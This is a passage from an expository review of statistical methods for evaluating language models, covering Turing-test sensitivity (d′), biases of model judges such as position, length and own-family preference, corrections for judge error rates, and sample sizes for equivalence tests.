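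When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20% to 80%, the base models raised their log-odds for "AI" by only 6% to 51% of the ideal 2.77. People also adjusted too little in the deepfake experiment with feedback. After post-training, five of the six models adjusted too much, shifting by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. This was partly because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The size of the shift also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the share of human texts first, one post-trained model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

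The models' answers about authorship were much less accurate than the information available to them allowed. Laubrock measured that information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict authorship from the models' internal activations.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers, d′ | Post-trained models' answers, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
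| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

Many of the values for answers are negative, so those models had reversed sensitivity. On the chat messages, most post-trained models took long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs than the human ones. The probes show that the information was in the text and was still present inside the model, but that the answer made little use of it or used it in reverse. They don't show that the models "knew" the right answer and withheld it, since a classifier that only counted words did slightly better on the chat messages (d′ = 1.73) than the typical probe.

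Post-training lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons with the original prompt, but only 8 of the 18 showed a drop with all three wordings that Laubrock tried. The larger commercial models in the same project did better, so the result may not apply to the models that companies now use as judges.

Training can correct such a judge on one kind of text and make it worse on another. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the training data of OLMo 2. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. The cues that distinguished AI news from human news made the judge do worse than chance on casual chat. Testing it only on news would not have revealed this failure.

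### What happens when neither answer is better?

Preference votes have no answer key, but researchers can construct pairs in which a judge should have no preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current", the term for the small current a light sensor produces in darkness, to mean any preference a judge shows between two exact copies of the same answer. In the paper's main experiment, two models judged 102 pairs of identical answers under each of two prompts and declared a tie every time.

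Exact copies are an easy test, because a judge only has to notice that the texts are identical. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues took 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every trial, Qwen2.5-14B in 99% of trials and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%.

The order of the answers explains much of this. Llama chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 32 pairs, but in another 27 it chose the same answer both times. Those 27 choices may not be mistakes, since two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in clarity.

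A stricter prompt, which asked for stronger grounds before naming a winner, reduced Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt also reduced how often the model chose the better answer, from 94% to 50%. The model called the other half ties.

A change in the tie threshold alone could produce both effects. If the perceived difference between two answers follows a bell curve, a 26% rate of false preferences puts the threshold 1.13 standard deviations from zero, and a 94% detection rate puts the true difference at 2.69. If the strict prompt raises the threshold to 2.69, the model should detect the better answer half the time and falsely prefer one answer in 0.7% of trials. Those predictions fit the results, but Usami and colleagues caution that their data are too sparse to show that the model's ability stayed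 the same.

On 204 comparisons in the main experiment, the strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16, but it also cut correct choices from 168 to 120 and raised ties from 1 to 67. Someone who uses the verdicts to reject a paper might accept that tradeoff, but someone who has to pick one of two answers would not.

### Position and family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which answers were shown had a very large effect on language models' judgments. The study used four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, as both candidates and judges. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

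Inconsistency alone can't produce a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge ignores position and chooses answer A with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so position must have influenced its verdicts on many of them.

Awuni and colleagues counted half a win for each candidate when the judge's verdict reversed after the answers were swapped. This cancels a pure preference for the first answer, but it also discards any information about quality in those verdicts. A regression with a position term, such as the OSCAR model, can recover some of that information.

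They also asked whether judges favour candidates from their own family. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others doesn't separate bias from the quality of the answers. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, with a difference of 16 points, and Yi looked fair, with a difference of about zero. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would have preferred Qwen's answers.

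The better comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both differences are 7.6 points, so the Yi judge was as biased as the Qwen judge, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden its bias. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7.

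The 6.7-point average overstates how much a judge adds to its own family's win rate, because the other judges also favour their own families and so give that judge's candidate less support. Averaged over the four families, a judge gave its own family 55.1% support, about 5 points above an even 50%.

Familiarity is a more promising explanation for why judges favor answers from their own model family than quality differences that only models in that family notice. Awuni and colleagues found that including human verdicts on some of the pairs did not reduce the estimated effect. Judges found answers from their own family easier to predict word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a panel of judges from several unrelated developers is safer than one judge. Moving away from an equal mix of families on the panel changed up to 18.5%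 of the outcomes.

### Do model judges prefer longer answers than people do?

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge named a winner. Winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

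Zarei and colleagues then had the summarising models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as the article. The longer summary now won 57% of the time, down from 74%, and the average difference in length was about one word. Bias may not explain the whole drop, because a longer first draft may have contained an extra finding that deserved to win. They had no human ratings to check this against.

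A cleaner test of length bias is to add words without adding content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, and other pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would choose them in both cases. The Claude model in the study chose the complete answer 96% of the time when the other was cut off, but slightly preferred the shorter answer when the longer one added no facts, so length bias is not inevitable in a model judge.

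People also prefer longer answers, so a judge meant to replace them should be compared with them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) makes this comparison in several languages. On average, the judges' preference for longer answers exceeded the human annotators' by 4.7 points. The excess was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. When the annotators called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a correction estimated in one language may not work in another.

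With length controlled, position became the main problem in the summary study. Judges that had to name a winner chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. A judge's "first-answer bias" may therefore be specific to one prompt layout.

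Zarei and colleagues reduced the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% when they let judges answer "equal" and asked them to assess each criterion before deciding. More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but would never identify the better response.

### The correction for known error rates

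Better prompts can reduce a judge's errors. Another approach is to measure the remaining errors and correct the final score for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose that a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. "Sensitivity" here is a hit rate, not d′. The judge's "correct" verdicts come from two sources, correct answers that it accepts and incorrect answers that it wrongly accepts:

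observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 and marks 55% of a chatbot's answers correct, the true rate is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. With the same judge, a chatbot that is always wrong would score 30% and one that is always right would score 80%. The correction rescales this 50-point range to run from 0% to 100%. The formula also works for win rates, with "people prefer this answer" in place of "this answer is correct".

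The denominator is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. When it is 0, the verdicts contain no information and the formula has no solution. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers.

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled and the model has judged. These estimates add uncertainty to the corrected score. If the judge in the example has a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected 50% has a margin of about ±12 points, even with unlimited verdicts on new answers. Asking people to label 200 of the chatbot's answers, without using the model judge, would give a margin of about ±7 points.

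Lee and colleagues calculate that a model judge whose two error rates are equal must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

The correction worked on the Chatbot Arena votes. It moved the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the calibration votes came from the same pool as the test votes. A weaker judge saves money only if researchers can reuse one calibration set for many models, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same across those models.

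### When the error rates change

The formula does still work when only the share of correct answers changes, for example from 50% in the calibration set to 80% for the new chatbot, because sensitivity and specificity describe correct and incorrect answers separately. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied this share in the calibration set and found that the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while a competing method was off by as much as 14 points.

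The correction can fail if the judge's criterion changes. The judge in the example has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. If rewording the prompt left d′ the same but raised c by 0.78, the average shift that Laubrock found when the answer options changed places, the judge would accept 52% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. A chatbot that is right half the time would then score 31%, and the old correction would turn this into 2%.

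A judge's error rates can also differ between two models under the same prompt. Suppose chatbots A and B are both right 50% of the time, but B's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. The judge marks 55% of A's answers and 60% of B's as correct. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 60% for B, which doubles B's false lead from 5 points to 10.

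Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real case. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

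Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B both got the winner wrong, and the correction made their errors 2.2 and 1.6 times as large, respectively. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would also have looked well supported. Mistral Large's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, found the right winner, though it put the lead at 14 or 15 points. It starts from the human-labelled share of correct answers for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that share, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, but the check uses some of the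 labels that sharing was meant to save.

A judge's error rate may depend on how capable the model being judged is. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge software fixes by 35 versions of a coding agent, then checked their verdicts against automated tests. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes when they came from better versions. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the version. Correcting each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

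A better agent's failed fixes are plausibly closer to a working solution and harder to reject. But some of them may have worked, because software tests sometimes fail correct fixes. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth. When a test failed a correct fix, a judge that accepted the fix was right but was counted as wrong.

### Human labels as the truth

This problem is worse when the labels are human preferences. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people agree or have some rule for settling disagreements. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs.

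If we apply the correction to its own calibration set, it returns exactly the rate in the human votes, whatever the judge's verdicts were. So a successful correction estimates how people would have voted, including any effect of length, position or labels on their votes. Suppose a chatbot's answers are no better than its rival's, but people choose them 60% of the time because they are longer. A model judge that ignored length would report 50%, and the correction would raise this to 60%.

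That result is right for predicting votes but wrong as a measure of quality. More labels from the same people would make the 60% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50%. Authorship judgments avoid this problem because their calibration labels record who wrote each text, not what anyone thought of it.

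## What study design separates the judge from the machine?

Each unknown in the model needs its own data. Estimating a judge's sensitivity and leaning requires verdicts on real humans, and estimating position bias requires showing pairs in both orders. To claim that judges can't tell two things apart, researchers need enough trials to detect a difference if there is one.

### Testing human-likeness

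The same judges should see human and machine items, in random order and under the same conditions. Both d′ and c combine a hit rate with a false-alarm rate, which makes little sense if the rates come from judges with different cut-offs. The human witnesses need as much preparation as the machine, because bored volunteers lower d′ just as a better machine does. Researchers can give witnesses the same instructions as the machine and pay them for convincing the judges.

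Judges should know that half the items are machine-made. Otherwise they will rely on their own guess at the proportion, which can decide most verdicts when the evidence is weak. Drawing each item at random is better than showing exactly ten of each kind, because a judge who keeps count could work out the last few. A study of expectations would instead give different groups of judges different proportions of machine-made items, to check that the proportion affects c but not d′.

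Each judge should rate many items on a scale, for example six steps from "surely machine" to "surely human". Researchers can use the ratings to plot an ROC curve and check the equal-spread assumption, and having many ratings per judge shows how much judges differ. About 20 ratings per judge are enough to describe a group, but it takes about 100 to assess individual judges. That many is feasible for short texts, but a hundred five-minute chats would take each judge more than eight hours.

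The results also need reference points. Testing a weak machine shows what d′ these judges reach when the difference is obvious, and skilled judges or a trained classifier can reveal differences that ordinary judges miss. ELIZA is much weaker than a modern chatbot, so an intermediate reference point is worth adding. In the three-party test, GPT-4.5 without its persona in effect provided one, with a d′ of 0.51 compared with ELIZA's 1.04.

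A forced choice is the simpler way to measure sensitivity, but it can't measure leaning. To measure both, a study can have judges rate single items and then choose between pairs of new ones.

### Testing preferences

The study should show judges every pair in both orders, so that researchers can estimate position bias separately from the gap in quality. It also needs three special kinds of pairs.

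The test set should include some pairs in which neither answer is better. Exact copies guarantee this but are easy to notice, so the set should also include reworded answers that independent reviewers consider equally good. If voters can declare a tie, these pairs show how often they name a winner without good reason. Usami and colleagues found no false preferences in 102 pairs of copies, but the true rate could still have been as high as 2.9%.

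In other pairs, one answer should be a copy of the other, about the same length but with a planted error such as a wrong dose or a missing step. These pairs have a known correct answer, which preference votes lack. They also expose judges who do well on the equal pairs only by always answering "tie". The errors should cover every type of task in the study, since a judge can do well on average but badly on one type. One model judge in the work by Usami and colleagues chose the reference answer 80% of the time overall, but only 38% on tasks about following precise instructions.

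Voters should also see some ordinary pairs twice, to show whether a close result comes from indifference or from firm and opposing tastes. Half of these repeats should swap left and right, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

### What the ELIZA check establishes

Many researchers let a machine pass if judges don't do significantly better than chance, but the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this criterion "requires confirming a null result", so they include ELIZA. A machine passes only if interrogators identify ELIZA, but not the machine, significantly more often than chance.

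In the 15-minute games, interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 79 times out of 95, so they can't all have been guessing, and the human witnesses can't all have been unconvincing.

Detecting ELIZA doesn't show that an experiment could have detected a smaller difference. In the five-minute games, interrogators were right about ELIZA 77% of the time. At that accuracy, an experiment needs about 25 games for an 80% chance of a significant result. If d′ is 0.2, interrogators are right 55.6% of the time, and the experiment needs about 620 games. An experiment with 36 games would detect ELIZA about 90% of the time, but it would miss a machine with a d′ of 0.5 about 70% of the time.

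ELIZA's failure is also weak evidence about which cues matter for a modern model. Interrogators may recognise ELIZA because it loses track of the conversation, which a modern model rarely does.

The problem with this argument concerns results near 50%, such as LLaMA's. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate doesn't depend on the argument because it differs significantly from 50%.

### How to show that a difference is small

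In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, and then have to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin of ±0.2, researchers test whether d′ is below +0.2 and whether it is above −0.2, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for d′ lies entirely within the margin. A small experiment has a wide interval, so it can't pass just because it had too little data to detect a difference.

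Here is how many independent judgments a forced choice needs for a margin of ±0.2:

1. A d′ of 0.2 corresponds to z = 0.2/√2 = 0.141, or 55.6% correct. The margin is therefore 5.62 percentage points on either side of 50%.
2. With n judgments, the standard error of the percentage correct is about 50/√n points.
3. To succeed at the 5% level, the result has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin.
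4. If d′ is really 0, chance can push the result too far in either direction. For 80% power, each direction may account for 10% of failures, which requires another 1.282 standard errors.

Together these give:

**5.62 = (1.645 + 1.282) × 50/√n**

so √n is about 26 and n is about 680. With 680 judgments, the machine passes if judges are right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time.

| Margin for d′ | Judges' accuracy at the edges | Independent judgments needed |
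|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 47.2% and 52.8% | 2,700 |
| ±0.2 | 44.4% and 55.6% | 680 |
| ±0.3 | 41.6% and 58.4% | 300 |
| ±0.5 | 36.2% and 63.8% | 110 |

These numbers assume that d′ is exactly 0. If the true d′ is 0.1, an experiment with 680 judgments would succeed only 43% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take nearly 2,000. A one-at-a-time test needs about twice as many judgments as a forced choice, roughly 1,350 for a margin of ±0.2, but judges read about the same number of texts because each forced choice includes two.

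The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which compares quality ratings of translations, used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between raters. For human-likeness, the margin should depend on how the machine will be used, because a d′ of 0.2 is hard to exploit in one message but grows to 1.4 over 50 independent messages from the same account.

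The same approach works for preference votes. Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which the whole interval for an effect must lie within a "region of practical equivalence". A common choice is about ±0.18 in log-odds, which for two chatbots means win rates between 45.5% and 54.5%. By the calculation above, showing that the win rates fall within this range would take about 1,060 independent votes.

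Researchers who didn't set a margin beforehand can still report the narrowest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a test of language models. Under the sensible interpretation in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), such margins rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided in advance what would be negligible.

### The Finnish test

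Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data. Each of the 36 participants judged one three-party game while serving as the human witness in another. In each round, the judge typed a question, saw a human's answer and the model's side by side, picked the one they thought was human, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

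The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had registered that the model would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance. It didn't (p = 0.865), so they concluded the model had passed.

A p-value that high may look like strong evidence of equality, but 36 games leave a wide range of possibilities open. "Undecided" also needs some care. These judges did choose a witness, but they gave the lowest confidence rating, and Segersven and Henttonen recoded their choices afterwards. The table shows the possible treatments:

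| The three undecided verdicts | Correct | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 17 of 33 | 0.05 | −0.6 to +0.7 |
| All counted as correct | 20 of 36 | 0.20 | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| All counted as wrong | 17 of 36 | −0.10 | −0.7 to +0.5 |

The best way to treat undecided verdicts is to restore the judges' original choices. The forced-choice formula already allows for unsure judges, and leaving out their verdicts removes the games in which the two witnesses were hardest to tell apart. With only three such verdicts, sample size matters far more than how they are treated. The treatment matters more for the 178 verdicts that judges gave after individual questions, of which 42 were undecided. Depending on how many of those 42 choices were correct, judges were right between 37% and 61% of the time.

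Without the undecided verdicts, the final verdicts show only that d′ lies within about ±0.6. The judges may have been as good as the interrogators who faced GPT-4 in 2024 (d′ = 0.34), or better, or they may have tended to mistake the model for the human. Showing that d′ lies within ±0.2 would take about 19 times as many games. The experiment also had no weak machine, so it lacks even the assurance an ELIZA check provides.

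The judges' reasons suggest that the answers did differ. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model was instructed to write casually, and it apparently wrote more casually than the real Finns. Judges who cited signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. Helpful and misleading cues can therefore cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the reasons after the game, so this isn't a controlled test of the cues, but a judge who distrusted colloquial Finnish might well have told this model apart from the humans.

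### Repeated judgments

The figure of 680 assumes independent judgments. Twenty verdicts from one person contain less information than single verdicts from twenty people, because that person may be unusually good or bad at the task. If judges' true d′ values have a spread of 0.5, as in the study of short news texts by Chein and colleagues, the requirements for a margin of ±0.2 become:

| Judgments per judge | Judges | Total judgments |
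|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 20 | 85 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 |

With fewer than about 54 judges, no number of judgments would be enough.

*BEAGLE* (2026) shows how this can change a conclusion. BEAGLE is a system that imitates students learning to program. 71 people watched replays of code being written and judged whether each came from a real student or an AI. They called 62.2% of the real replays and 56.6% of the AI replays real, which gives a d′ of 0.15. The researchers also ran an equivalence test on d′, which few others have done, and the result supported a d′ within ±0.3 of zero (p = 0.038).

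But their standard error of 0.087 is the value for 852 independent judgments, but each person made 12 of them. If the judges' true d′ values had a spread of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.105 and p about 0.07, so the test would fail. It would also fail with any other spread above about 0.3. The margin is also generous, since GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 in 2024 was barely outside it.

A hierarchical probit model accounts for repeated judgments by estimating how much judges vary and how much texts vary. Scheduling can also avoid some of the repetition. In their five-minute three-party games, Jones and Bergen had each interrogator judge one machine from each of four groups, so none judged the same machine twice.

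### Perfect scores and small samples

Adding half a trial to each of the four cells, the common fix for rates of 0% or 100%, is called the log-linear correction:

**corrected hit rate = (hits + ½) / (human trials + 1)**

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared this log-linear correction with a common alternative that changes only rates of exactly 0% or 100%. In the simulations, the log-linear correction usually gave estimates closer to the true d′ and its errors were always underestimates, whereas the alternative could err in either direction. Errors were largest for judges who strongly favoured one answer. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average d′ of only 0.56. Rating scales reduce the problem because researchers can merge neighbouring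 steps until no rate is extreme.

After correction, the d′ for a perfect score depends on the number of trials, so it isn't a real measurement of how good the judge is. A judge who correctly labels 10 human and 10 machine texts gets a d′ of 3.4, and one who correctly labels 100 of each gets 5.2.

Shrinkage is especially dangerous in an equivalence test because it makes judges look closer to guessing. If every judge sees one human and one machine, and researchers average the judges' corrected d′ values, a true d′ of 1 comes out as about 0.52. Researchers should fit one model to all the verdicts instead of averaging a separate d′ for each judge.

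*The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) recommends 50 to 100 trials of each kind when d′ is below 3. It also warns against comparing groups with different numbers of trials. In simulated experiments where every participant had a d′ of 2.56, half judged 20 items of each kind and half judged 80. The group that judged fewer items appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%.

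### Costs, and when a pass rate is enough

The full protocol is practical for short texts, since 1,700 comparisons at half a minute each take about 14 hours of judges' time. Live conversation takes far more time because every game also occupies a human witness. Even 680 independent five-minute games take about 113 hours of judges' and witnesses' time, not counting instructions and waiting. A team that doesn't have this much time can still publish its interval without using the word "indistinguishable".

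Sometimes researchers want the result to include the judges' bias. A bank may want to know what share of its customers would mistake a fraudulent chatbot for a person. Those customers' trust and expectations should affect the result, so the pass rate is the right measure, and testing about 385 randomly chosen customers would estimate it to within 5 percentage points. The setting has to be realistic, though, because Jones and Bergen point out that people outside an experiment may not be alert to deception, so laboratory rates probably understate how often they would be fooled.

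Pass rates can also rank several machines within one experiment if researchers assign judges at random and the judges don't know which machine they will meet, because each machine's judges then start with the same cut-off on average. Similarly, a win rate is enough to predict which of two answers a website's current users will choose, but not to predict what different users will choose or to measure quality.

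### What to publish

| Publish | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate, with counts | How often did judges call humans and machines human? |
| d′, or d_a from ratings, with its interval | How well could these judges tell them apart? |
| c, with the share of machines that judges expected | How readily did they answer "human"? |
| Margin set in advance and 90% interval for d′ | How large a difference might the test have missed? |
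| Number of judges, judgments per judge and spread in d′ | Does the average hide very good or very bad judges? |
| Results for a weak machine and for skilled judges or a classifier | Could the test detect a difference, and did ordinary judges miss one? |
| Win rate in each order | How much did position influence the votes? |
| Winners named in equal pairs | How often did voters prefer an answer without good reason? |
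| Planted errors found | Could voters recognise a better answer? |
| Agreement on repeated pairs | Were voters indifferent, or did they have firm and different tastes? |
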